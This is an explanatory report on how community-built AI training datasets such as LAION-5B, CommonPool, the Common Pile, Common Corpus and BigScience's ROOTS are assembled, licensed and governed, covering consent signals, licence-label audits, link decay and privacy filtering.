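# Governance Failures and Safeguards in Community-Built AI Training Datasets

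## Community-built datasets and the people who make and use them

AI models learn from training datasets, which are large collections of text, images, sound or video. A community-built dataset is one that volunteers, a nonprofit or an open research collaboration put together and publish. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion image links with captions, which a small German nonprofit released in 2022. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney learned partly from it. The nonprofit withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries.

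A dataset's curators are the people or organization that select, filter and publish its items. The curators of a community-built dataset may have none of the lawyers, budget or chain of command that a company building its own dataset usually has. Strangers can also copy and build on whatever these curators publish. Governing such a dataset means deciding who chooses what goes in, who checks it, who can object, and who can take something out.

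### Why people build them

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it. Google trained its BASIC model on 6.6 billion pairs, which it also kept private. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) argue that keeping these datasets private concentrated the research in a few industrial laboratories and made it harder for anyone else to examine or extend the work. They also showed that models trained on LAION-400M, an earlier open dataset about the size of OpenAI's, matched or came close to OpenAI's CLIP models on a wide range of tests.

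The founders' motives were partly political. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher near Hamburg, feared what would happen if one, two or three companies controlled this kind of data, according to *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* (Gulf News, reprinting an April 2023 Bloomberg story). Two co-founders from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre gave a similar reason in Helmholtz's *Artificial Intelligence for All!* (2023), saying that the companies' data and methods were closed to the public.

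Abeba Birhane, a researcher who has studied LAION's data, told Bloomberg that the field had traditionally assumed it needs no consent, with "a sense of entitlement" to whatever is on the web. Schuhmann answered that heavy regulation would leave only a few big companies able to meet the formal requirements. Both can be right. Outsiders can examine public datasets in ways they cannot examine private ones, and most of what is known about the contents of web-scraped image data comes from public datasets. But publishing a dataset also distributes any harmful material in it to everyone who downloads it.

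### The main projects

**LAION** (Large-scale AI Open Network) grew out of a chat server for AI enthusiasts. Its contributors worked on LAION-5B without pay, with sponsorship from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, first gave the group computing time worth roughly $9,000 or $10,000. LAION's *Team* page lists Schuhmann as organizational lead and Jenia Jitsev of Jülich as scientific lead. LAION now has 21 people on its core team and asks the public for money, computing or storage.

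**Common Crawl** is a California nonprofit that has copied web pages into a public archive since 2008. Others use the archive to make datasets, including LAION-5B. Common Crawl has about 18 staff, and Gil Elbaz chairs its board. An Elbaz family trust paid for almost everything for over fifteen years, as Common Crawl's executive director explains in Skrenta (2025), *Setting the Record Straight*. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl says its corporate donations cover a small fraction of its needs.

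**BigScience** was a research workshop of more than a thousand people that Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022. It produced a multilingual text corpus, ROOTS, and a language model, BLOOM, using time on a national supercomputer granted by French public bodies. **BigCode**, which Hugging Face leads with the software company ServiceNow, followed in 2022. It applied the same open format to code, and its dataset is called The Stack.

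**EleutherAI** also began on a chat server, in 2020, and soon published The Pile, a large English text dataset. It became a nonprofit research institute in 2023, with donations from companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. **Mozilla Common Voice** gets its data from volunteers instead of the web. Since 2017, they have read sentences aloud and checked one another's recordings. The Mozilla Foundation runs the project, with grants from funders such as Nvidia and the Gates Foundation.

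Nearly all of these datasets involved company money or staff, so "community-built" describes how people made and released a dataset, not whether industry took part. One example is DataComp CommonPool, the largest image-text dataset discussed here. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the paper by its makers, lists affiliations with Apple, Google Research and Snorkel AI, as well as LAION and many universities.

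### From a web page to a model

Suppose a wedding photographer posts a picture of a guest on her website. She adds the alt text "guest dancing at a summer wedding" to the page's code to describe the image for people who cannot see it.

Common Crawl's software visits the page and archives its code, which includes the picture's address and alt text. Some months later, LAION's scripts search Common Crawl's metadata files for image tags with alt text, find this one, and fetch the picture from the photographer's server. Schuhmann and colleagues ran about 300 small cloud machines at once. Each processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, or 200,000 to 300,000 links a minute in total.

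The scripts drop images smaller than 5 kilobytes and captions shorter than five characters. Then CLIP converts the picture into a list of numbers, *u*, and the caption into another, *v*, and the scripts compute the cosine similarity of the two:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the caption fits the picture by CLIP's measure. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. LAION ran separate classifiers for explicit and illegal content, but the main test for inclusion in LAION-5B was whether the caption matched the picture, which did not measure whether the guest or the photographer would have agreed to its use.

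After the wedding picture passes, LAION adds a row to a table with the picture's web address, caption, dimensions, similarity score and two classifier scores (one for explicit content, one for watermarks), then discards the picture. Hugging Face hosts the table. A model developer downloads it and runs img2dataset, a free program that downloads each picture again from its web address. LAION estimated that ten machines could download all the pictures in a week. The developer then has a copy of the wedding picture and uses it in training.

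A trained model can reproduce some of the images it was trained on, even though it does not store them as files. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, cite earlier experiments in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen generated near-copies of training images when prompted with their captions.

CommonPool was built in much the same way, on a larger scale. Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion candidate links from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion of them and got 16.8 billion pictures with captions. Filtering out explicit or abusive content left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of test images left 13.1 billion. They randomly selected 12.8 billion of these for the dataset.

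### Why curators publish links without pictures

LAION-5B and CommonPool are link datasets, which list image addresses and captions and leave each user to download the images. The two reasons for this format are size and copyright. In the *LAION-5B* datasheet, the curators wrote that there were too many images to offer as an archive. LAION also owns none of the images, and its *FAQ* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". LAION therefore says that anyone who wants an image removed should write to the website that hosts it, although it accepts requests to delete entries that contain personal data.

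That FAQ no longer describes everything LAION publishes. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) downloaded 80 million videos for the video dataset *LAION-BVD*, and they give the raw files to research institutions that accept the terms of use. LAION's *Dataset Versions* page lists both link-only editions and collections of actual clips, audio and frames on Hugging Face. LAION holds and distributes the media in those collections, and it can delete items from its own copy.

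The contents of a link dataset depend on thousands of website owners who may never have heard of it, and some links stop working. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried no longer worked. Hong and colleagues tried to download a random 12.8 million CommonPool entries in April 2025, and 21.4% failed. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports the newest figure, a 23.9% failure rate across 371.8 million DataComp links tried by April 2026. The samples and download settings differ, so these figures do not form a clean trend.

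Older links are much less likely to still work. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which presents a dataset of German academic web pages and documents, reports that in August 2026, 75% of the web pages from a June 2025 crawl could still be fetched, but only 19% of those from February 2013. The losses include pages whose sites now disallow crawling, so they are larger than decay alone would cause.

Some of the dead links fail because the server denies access. In the 2026 DataComp download, about 24 million of the 89 million failures returned an access-denied code, slightly more than came from missing pages. A website owner who blocks downloads this way keeps the picture from later users, but developers who downloaded it earlier still have it.

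The files behind working links can change too. Someone who buys an expired web domain can put a different picture at the old address, and every later user will pair it with the old caption. Gadre and colleagues guard against this by publishing an exact hash of each image, a value that changes if any bit of the file changes. Users can compare hashes and discard any image that doesn't match, though a harmless change such as recompression also fails the check.

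Two laboratories that download the same link dataset a year apart therefore train on different images, which is a problem for projects meant to make research reproducible. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls LAION-5B impossible to reproduce in full. Auditors also cannot see exactly what a developer trained on unless the developer kept a copy and will share it.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) points out that repeated downloading also costs money, and that the websites' owners, many of them public institutions, pay for the traffic. The dataset's curators solved both problems by choosing public domain images and storing the files themselves, but only curators who have the right to copy what they collect can do this.

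### Who does what

Hong and colleagues group the people and organisations involved with a web-scraped dataset by three stages: the internet, the dataset and its use. The six roles below matter most for governance.

| Role | Term in Hong and colleagues | What the role involves | In the wedding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Data subject | The person an item is about | The guest |
| Website owner | Site host | Maintains the website and sets the terms of access | The photographer |
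| Crawler | Web archiver | Copies pages from across the web into an archive | Common Crawl |
| Curator | Dataset curator | Selects, filters and formats the items | LAION |
| Distribution platform | Dataset distributor | Hosts the dataset for others to download | Hugging Face |
| Model developer | Dataset user | Downloads the dataset, usually to train a model | Stability AI |

They also distinguish the data subject from the uploader and the copyright holder. The guest may not know the picture is online. The photographer who uploaded it probably owns the copyright and could license the picture for training without asking the guest.

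One organisation can fill several roles, and in LAION's case the roles overlapped. Stability AI sponsored LAION-5B, trained a commercial product on part of it and hired two LAION researchers. Robin Rombach, a co-author of Stable Diffusion, appears on LAION's list of members. None of this is improper in itself, but it means the curator and the largest early user were not independent of each other. Because the law attaches different duties to different roles, it matters which role each party was playing.

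### What governance has to cover

Political economist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize for her work on how groups manage shared resources, found that long-lasting arrangements for fisheries, forests and irrigation tend to have clear boundaries, rules that the people affected can help to change, monitoring, graduated penalties, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies her principles to AI in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. He notes that copying a dataset does not use it up, but people must still curate, document and host it, and their labour is scarce.

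Ostrom distinguished a commons, which a defined community runs by its own rules, from open access, where anyone may take from the resource and nobody is in charge. LAION-5B at its release was closer to open access. The team set the similarity thresholds, automatic classifiers did most of the checking, and people who objected could use a web form or email. Data subjects had no part in setting the rules. The curators also had little control over users. They wrote that "under no circumstance should any models be put into production" with the dataset as it stood, but released it under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had trained on a curated subset.

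That warning appears in the dataset's datasheet, a standard questionnaire that curators fill in and publish with their data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the form in 2018, modeling it on the sheets that come with electronic components. It covers why and how the curators made the dataset, what it contains, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. In the fairly candid *LAION-5B* datasheet, the curators acknowledge that the data includes sensitive content, that nobody notified the people in it, and that they cannot guarantee the linked images will continue to exist. But curators fill in datasheets about their own work, so a datasheet's accuracy is limited by how well they know what they collected.

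People can know little about the contents of datasets this large. A person viewing one image-text pair per second, eight hours a day for 220 days a year, would need about 920 years to view all of LAION-5B and about 2,000 for CommonPool. LAION's present core team of 21, doing nothing else, would need 44 years for LAION-5B alone, and one second is hardly enough to recognize a scanned document as someone's passport. In practice, software decides on nearly every item, and people see only samples, search results and complaints.

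## Choosing sources and checking permission

Curators can collect whatever a crawler reaches and leave out works whose owners have refused permission, or they can collect only what owners have licensed for reuse. LAION-5B and CommonPool drew on the open web, and their filters did not check for permission. Two newer text datasets, the Common Pile and Common Corpus, contain only text that their curators believe is openly licensed or in the public domain (free of copyright). Both approaches rely on permission signals that somebody attached to the work, and those signals are patchy.

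### How owners permit or refuse use

In the United States, copyright begins as soon as someone fixes an original work in a tangible form. The wedding photographer therefore owns the rights to her picture even if she writes nothing on it, and the lack of a notice does not give others permission to use it. She or her web host can state explicitly whether others may use it in six common ways.

| Signal | Who sets it | What happens to it in a link dataset |
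|---|---|---|
| Licence, such as Creative Commons | Copyright holder, usually on the web page | Lost, because the dataset leaves out the page's address |
| Copyright notice ("© Jane Doe 2021") | Copyright holder, on the page, in the caption or in the picture | Survives only in the caption or the picture |
| Image metadata | Photographer, or her camera or editing software, inside the file | Missing from the table of links, but may come back with the download |
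| Watermark | Photographer or picture agency | Stays in the picture, where software has to recognise it |
| Terms of service | Website owner | Lost with the page's address |
| robots.txt | Website owner | Governs the original crawl, but rarely the later downloads |

A site's robots.txt file lists which parts of the site named crawlers may visit. Software can read it easily, but obeying it is largely voluntary. Site owners can state much more specific preferences in their terms of service, but most crawlers ignore that text.

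As Lee, Hong and colleagues point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), the scripts that build a link dataset copy each image's own address and alt text, but not the address of the page where the image appeared. This omission does the most damage because many websites keep their pictures on another company's servers. If a photographer stored hers with Amazon, anyone checking the image's address for terms would find Amazon's, which don't show what she wanted.

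### What the signals show in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues looked in CommonPool for all of these signals except page-level licences. The dataset comes in four sizes, each contained in the next, and they used the two smallest, with 12.8 million and 128 million entries. They kept the entries with English captions and downloaded every picture that was still available, leaving 4.8 million and 47.7 million pictures.

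They searched for copyright claims in the captions, the visible text in the pictures, and the copyright field in the metadata. In the larger subset, 1.22 million pictures (2.55%) had at least one claim. The share in the smaller subset was almost identical, so they extrapolated to an estimate of about 122 million pictures for all of CommonPool. Roughly nine in ten of the claims were in the metadata, and the three searches hardly overlapped. A curator who searched only the captions would have found about 8% of the pictures with claims.

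The figure of 122 million counts pictures whose downloaders would struggle to argue that they didn't know about the copyright. It leaves out entries with captions in other languages and pictures that had already disappeared. It doesn't measure how many owners refused permission, since a photographer can put her name on a picture and still license it freely.

Watermarks were harder to count. The researchers labelled 955 random CommonPool pictures by hand and found watermarks on 106 of them, or 11%, which puts the true share between 9% and 13% with 95% confidence. Then they tried four detectors on the same pictures, to see whether software could do the job for the rest. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that really have a watermark) with recall (the share of watermarked pictures that the detector flags):

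F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A version of the image model YOLOv8 was the best watermark detector on a standard test, with a score of 97, but it scored only 47 on the CommonPool pictures. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 129 pictures, of which 55 had watermarks, and missed another 51 that had them. Its accuracy was 87%, lower than the 89% it would have scored by calling every picture clean.

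The F1 score fell partly because watermarks are rarer in web images than in the standard test, where half the pictures have them. False alarms lower precision more when watermarks are rare. But with the same error rates as on the standard test, rarity alone would have lowered the score only to the high 80s. The score fell further because many web images contain writing, and the detectors often flagged ordinary text as a watermark. The best of the four detectors on web images, a model built to read text, had an F1 score of 55.

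LAION-5B includes a watermark score for every picture, which developers might reasonably use to avoid watermarked work. Lee and colleagues tested the score on 1,308 hand-labelled pictures. At the usual cut-off, only about a third of the pictures it flagged had a watermark, and it missed nearly half of the watermarked pictures.

Two people read and classified the terms of service of the 50 domains that supply the most pictures, which account for about 45% of each English subset. About 60% of the pictures from these domains came from sites that forbid scraping, meaning automated bulk downloading, and a third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use. Only 3% came from sites that forbid both scraping and AI use.

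These percentages cover only the largest domains in CommonPool, and they are based on the domain that delivered each image. About 46% of the images from these domains came from content delivery networks or website hosting services, whose terms may differ from those of the site that displayed the image. The researchers could not correct for this without page addresses, and they recommend that curators of future link datasets publish those addresses.

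### Refusals that came after the crawl

CommonPool's links come from Common Crawl snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, as Hong and colleagues note. Few website owners then refused AI crawlers by name. OpenAI and Google did not announce names that owners could block, GPTBot and Google-Extended, until 2023.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, tracked how 14,000 web domains restricted the use of their content from January 2016 to April 2024. The domains supply three text datasets made from Common Crawl. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) followed each domain's robots.txt file and terms through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from domains that completely blocked at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains,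 it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

Longpre and colleagues do not treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent. A site owner who set no restrictions in 2019 may have been content to let others train models on the site, or may never have imagined that anyone would.

Similar refusals now cover many of CommonPool's pictures. In the smaller English subset, Lee and colleagues found robots.txt rules covering 1.13 million pictures from the top domains, and 48% of those pictures were on servers that ban GPTBot completely. About 314,000 were on servers that ban Common Crawl's own crawler, even though Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. The researchers suspect that the owners added the ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages. However, Common Crawl's crawler visits the page, while the researchers read the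 rules of the server that holds the picture, so that server may have banned the crawler all along. People who download CommonPool today still fetch these pictures, because their software does not identify itself as GPTBot or any other banned crawler, and so rules against named crawlers do not apply to it.

Refusing Common Crawl directly does not remove pages from the old snapshots either. Skrenta explains that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, Common Crawl leaves the refused pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received, because many users of the archive did not know about them. Curators working from an old snapshot can now check it against the list, but they are not required to.

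Publishers want more than an opt-out list. A group of 20, including CNN and NBC, opted out in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June a trade body for digital publishers sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter and demanded that it also remove older material, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The letter argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and that anyone who wants to copy material should therefore ask first.

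Even a website owner who acts in time can get robots.txt wrong, because its rules apply to named crawlers rather than to uses of the data. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had banned crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler it runs. An owner who is willing to appear in search results but not in training data has to know what each crawler is for and keep up as companies add new ones.

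A replacement has been slow to arrive. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to give owners a common vocabulary for such preferences. The vocabulary was due that September, but the group's final call for comments brought unexpected objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group has since cut back the disputed terms, and an IETF summary of its work confirms that it is not building any means of enforcement. The August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), still opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

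### Starting from openly licensed text

A curator who collects only licensed work doesn't have to guess whether a rights holder's silence means consent. EleutherAI and its partners took this approach in June 2025 with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, code and wikis. Its predecessor, The Pile, had included Books3, a collection of pirated books.

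*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) accepts a licence only if it lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. Creative Commons licences that require credit (CC BY) or require adaptations to carry the same licence (CC BY-SA) qualify, but those that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not. The dataset also excludes text written by language models trained on unlicensed data, because nobody has established who may license it.

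Common Corpus has more tokens, about two trillion. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process. The Paris company Pleias built it with support from French public bodies and several nonprofits. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe six collections in *Common Corpus*: government, culture, science, code, web and structured data. At least nine languages have ten billion tokens or more.

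The main threat to both datasets is false relicensing, which researchers often call license laundering. Someone copies a protected work, uploads it elsewhere and labels it as free to use. A filter that checks only the label will let the work through. The curator therefore has to find out whether the copyright holder chose the label, and the two teams do this quite differently.

YouTube uploaders can mark a video as CC BY whether or not they own what is in it. Common Corpus includes transcripts of 2,063,066 videos with that mark. Kandpal and colleagues rejected this collection. They instead picked out by hand more than 2,000 channels that publish original material, and transcribed about 1.1 million videos from those channels.

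The teams also disagree about OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. Most of Common Corpus's science collection consists of papers that OpenAlex lists as CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain. Kandpal and colleagues left OpenAlex out because they consider its licence records too unreliable, and instead used sources such as PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers.

A genuine Creative Commons licence on a website may not cover everything there. A blog, for example, may carry the mark only because it credits one borrowed photograph. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for these marks, then manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered all the content. Langlais and colleagues postponed this kind of search, citing the same problem.

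For old books, Pleias relies on established libraries and archives to confirm that the copyright has expired. Without that confirmation, it applies its own test, based partly on the author's lifespan and the work's date. Both teams took code from The Stack, BigCode's dataset, so they rely partly on licence information that others collected.

The Common Pile's method is stricter because it checks where a label came from. Its makers still concede that the dataset probably contains some falsely licensed text, that owners may have changed their licences since late 2024, and that a public-domain government report can quote a protected book. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, also suggests that the Common Pile's curation may guard against wrong licences in a way that Common Corpus's does not. But that is a judgement about method, and neither team estimates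 what share of its documents has a wrong licence. An outside audit of a random sample would be more informative than either team's description of its own precautions.

An open licence does not establish that everyone concerned agreed to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that authors who chose one may never have thought about that use. The people mentioned in a text have no say in how it is used. For example, a public-domain court judgment can name a witness who never agreed to its publication or reuse.

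### How often licence labels are wrong

The best-known figures on false labels come from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, October 2023), which traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Annotators first gathered every licence listed for a dataset on GitHub, on Hugging Face and in its paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data, not just to the accompanying code. Finally, they sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require credit or require adaptations to carry the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

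More than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on the hosting sites. After the annotators searched for the missing licences, 30% of the datasets still had no known licence. Of the Hugging Face labels they analysed, 66% put the dataset in a different category of use from the one its authors had chosen, often a more permissive one. The journal version, *A large scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*, gives the error rate more cautiously as over 50%.

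The method catches people who relabel someone else's dataset, but not authors who had no right to license the text, because the annotators took each author's own claim as the standard. The initiative's records were still useful to Kandpal and colleagues, who used them to choose fine-tuning datasets for the Common Pile. By the end of 2024 the initiative had extended its work to nearly 4,000 datasets, including speech and video.

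Later audits show little sign of improvement. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, cite a figure of 74.7% for the share of Hugging Face datasets without a recognisable licence tag. That figure covers the whole site, while the 2023 audit covered popular fine-tuning datasets, so comparing the two does not show a trend.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), a companion audit, checked 1,015 datasets that did have permissive labels, such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences let people do almost anything with a work as long as they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. This fault differs from the one the Data Provenance Initiative found in 2023, because the label may be exactly what the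 author intended. But later users have no notice to pass on and cannot easily show what the author permitted.

*Don't Trust the Label*, from July 2026, traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms carried through to the application 95.1% of the time, but share-alike terms, which require adaptations to keep the same licence, did so only 4.7% of the time. None of the 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, kept that restriction.

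Only about 7% of Hugging Face models declare their training data, so the audited chains may not be typical. The audit also compares labels, not legal rights, and lawyers still dispute whether a model must inherit the terms of its training data.

A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. The Pile is among the most influential datasets, with 2,139 downstream applications. Because the problem is so concentrated, much of the confusion would clear up if the curators of a few dozen popular datasets documented where their material came from.

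### What models trained on licensed text can do

Restricting the sources lowers performance somewhat, though less than sceptics might have expected in 2023. Kandpal and colleagues first trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on a cleaned and reweighted version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed datasets, including Common Corpus, on every test, and beat the one trained on The Pile on all but two. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered dataset of unlicensed web text, scored higher on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on academic knowledge and worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because personal blogs and hobby sites rarely carry open licences.

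The comparison is somewhat unfair to Common Corpus. The tests were in English, and much of Common Corpus is not.

The team then trained two models, each with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Comma v0.1-1T, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of the same size trained with the same amount of computation, such as the first Llama, on more than half the tests. Comma v0.1-2T, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both on most tests.

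Pleias trained smaller models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Langlais and colleagues describe the models' results as comparable to those of others their size. The larger model did match Google's Gemma 3 1B closely on a multilingual grammar test, scoring 0.797 against Gemma's 0.799. But it scored only 0.526 and 0.541 on two tests of multilingual reasoning, where Gemma scored about 0.59 and guessing would score 0.5. The team says that Common Corpus is currently large enough only for small models.

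Curators are still finding more licensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, nearly half of it from news. But supply depends heavily on how strictly curators define "open". KL3M, another licensed dataset, excludes even CC BY-SA text, so its three terabytes are almost all government documents. The shortage is far worse for images. CommonCanvas, a collection of Creative Commons images for training image generators, has about 70 million images, while CommonPool has more than 180 times as many.

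## How BigScience planned the governance of its multilingual corpus

BigScience asked speakers of each language to suggest sources and planned to agree terms with the institutions that held the text, whereas the Common Pile and Common Corpus teams, a few years later, decided what to collect by checking licences. BigScience trained its model BLOOM on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages, 13 of them programming languages. Participants chose the sources of most of the text, but BigScience ran out of time to set up the organisation it had designed to look after the corpus.

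### A charter and 30 working groups

BigScience began in January 2021, when it requested time on the French supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), Hugging Face and French language researchers founded the project, then contacted grassroots groups, national libraries and universities outside their own networks to recruit more participants. Participants could join several working groups or start new ones, and the number of groups grew from ten in the first proposal to 30.

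According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), four of BigScience's groups built the corpus. Data Governance worked out how BigScience should use and release text, and Data Sourcing and Preparation collected and cleaned it. The Privacy group handled personal information, and Legal Scholarship studied the law in the countries involved.

The whole project shared an ethical charter that commits participants to openness, reproducibility, responsibility, diversity and inclusivity. Volunteers drafted it in fortnightly calls and written comments. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a case study by some of the organisers, reports that participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for long ethical discussions but left less room to argue over individual points.

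*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Data Governance group also wrote its own list of eight values. Three co-leads wrote most of the planning documents. One of them marked every value that the documents stated or implied, and about ten people then discussed and defined these values in meetings. The list includes privacy, consent, the right to contest the use of one's data, and "just rewards", meaning a share in the data's benefits. The inclusion of "just rewards" reflects a warning from participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia that fully open data can be exploitative.

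The group later grew to more than 50 people, who learned about the values as they joined. Jernite and colleagues recognise that people who set standards first tend to protect their own interests, so the list includes a commitment to revise the values as participants' needs change.

### Sources nominated by speakers

BigScience started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. On the advice of language communities, it expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent participants could add another language if they promised to choose its sources and guide the cleaning. BigScience adopted this rule because the makers of earlier multilingual datasets had let software identify the languages and had often ended up with text very different from what they intended.

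The sourcing group held hackathons with local research communities, including Machine Learning Tokyo, LatinX in AI and Masakhane, which works on African languages. Participants described each source in a shared catalogue before anyone collected its text. They listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Other volunteers then gathered the text and put it in a common format. They kept enough information with each document to trace it to its source.

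Participants also named 456 websites, mainly to broaden the geographical range of the larger languages. BigScience extracted the text of these sites, and of those in the catalogue, from 18 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 and 2021 rather than crawling the sites itself. After cleaning, this text came to about 39 gigabytes, or 2% of the corpus, and three quarters of it was Spanish.

Participants selected and documented the sources for 62% of ROOTS. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a dataset of web text that other researchers had extracted from a February 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. Laurençon and colleagues explain that earlier large models had relied on web text, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM harder to compare with them. They add that the selected sources provided only about two thirds of the text needed to make the best use of the computing grant.

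The 62% does not measure consent, because participants rarely owned the sources they nominated. Many of those sources were also existing datasets with their own permission problems. Much of the Chinese text comes from WuDao, which its makers collected from the web, and the Nepali text comes from a dataset based on Common Crawl.

Code makes up about a tenth of the corpus. The GitHub portion contains only files under the GPL, a share-alike software licence, because of a bug rather than a deliberate choice.

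Speakers could nominate only text that had already been digitised. English supplies 30% of the corpus, Simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. The Niger-Congo languages together supply 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.025%. Le Scao and colleagues list 170 kilobytes, less text than a short novel, for Chitumbuka, which is spoken in Malawi and Zambia.

### Cleaning rules for each language

The cleaning team wanted to keep text "written by humans for humans" and remove spam, page code and machine-made filler. For the web text from OSCAR, the team's software calculated several measures for each page. Native speakers of 13 languages chose the cut-offs, using a tool that showed which pages each cut-off would remove.

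One of the measures detects repetition. The software counts every run of *n* characters on a page, with *n* set separately for each language. If there are *N* different runs, it takes the *k* most frequent, where *k* is the square root of *N*, rounded down:

repetition ratio = (sum of the *k* largest counts) / (sum of all counts)

The string "ok_ok_good_ok" contains eleven runs of three characters, nine of them distinct. The three most frequent account for five of the eleven, so the ratio is 5/11, or 0.45. The software discards any page whose ratio is above the cut-off for its language.

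Another filter targeted pornographic spam by counting words on a list. Speakers were told to keep only words that always have a pornographic sense, and to delete insults, medical terms and all words for race or sexual orientation. A cruder list used for an earlier English dataset had also removed text by and about LGBTQ people and text in African American English. BigScience's filter removed about 1% of the pages in each language.

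The combined filters removed 5% of the Basque pages and 49% of the Bengali ones. Differences in the pages themselves must explain some of that gap. But Laurençon and colleagues credit just one native speaker of each of these languages with helping to set its cut-offs, so one person's judgement could have a large effect on a language's share of the corpus.

### Removing personal data

BigScience removed personal data by using regular expressions (search patterns for text in a predictable form) to replace email addresses, phone and card numbers, social media handles and IP addresses. The team ran these patterns only on the OSCAR text, which it considered the greatest privacy risk, and accepted that they would sometimes delete harmless numbers.

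Patterns like these cannot detect names or sentences about someone's illness. Some members of the project had built a more capable tool, muliwai, for more than 100 languages. It marked the likely names in a sentence, translated the sentence into another language, and checked whether the same names appeared in the translation. BigScience dropped muliwai because the corpus was too large, nobody could fully assess the tool's effect on the text, and the date for using the supercomputer was approaching.

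Laurençon and colleagues admit that the removal of personal data was "far from exhaustive". They add that it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote a crawled text and ask for their consent.

### The planned network of providers and hosts

For the longer term, the Data Governance group designed a network of institutions that would hold text and control access to it. Jernite and colleagues define six roles, and one organisation may fill several of them.

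| Role | What the role involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holder | Has rights over the text, as its author, its owner or a person it describes | A journalist, or someone named in an article |
| Data provider | Brings text into the network and sets conditions for its use | A newspaper |
| Data host | Stores the text, controls access and deletes items after valid complaints | A national library |
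| Data modeler | Requests access in order to study the text or train models | A university laboratory |
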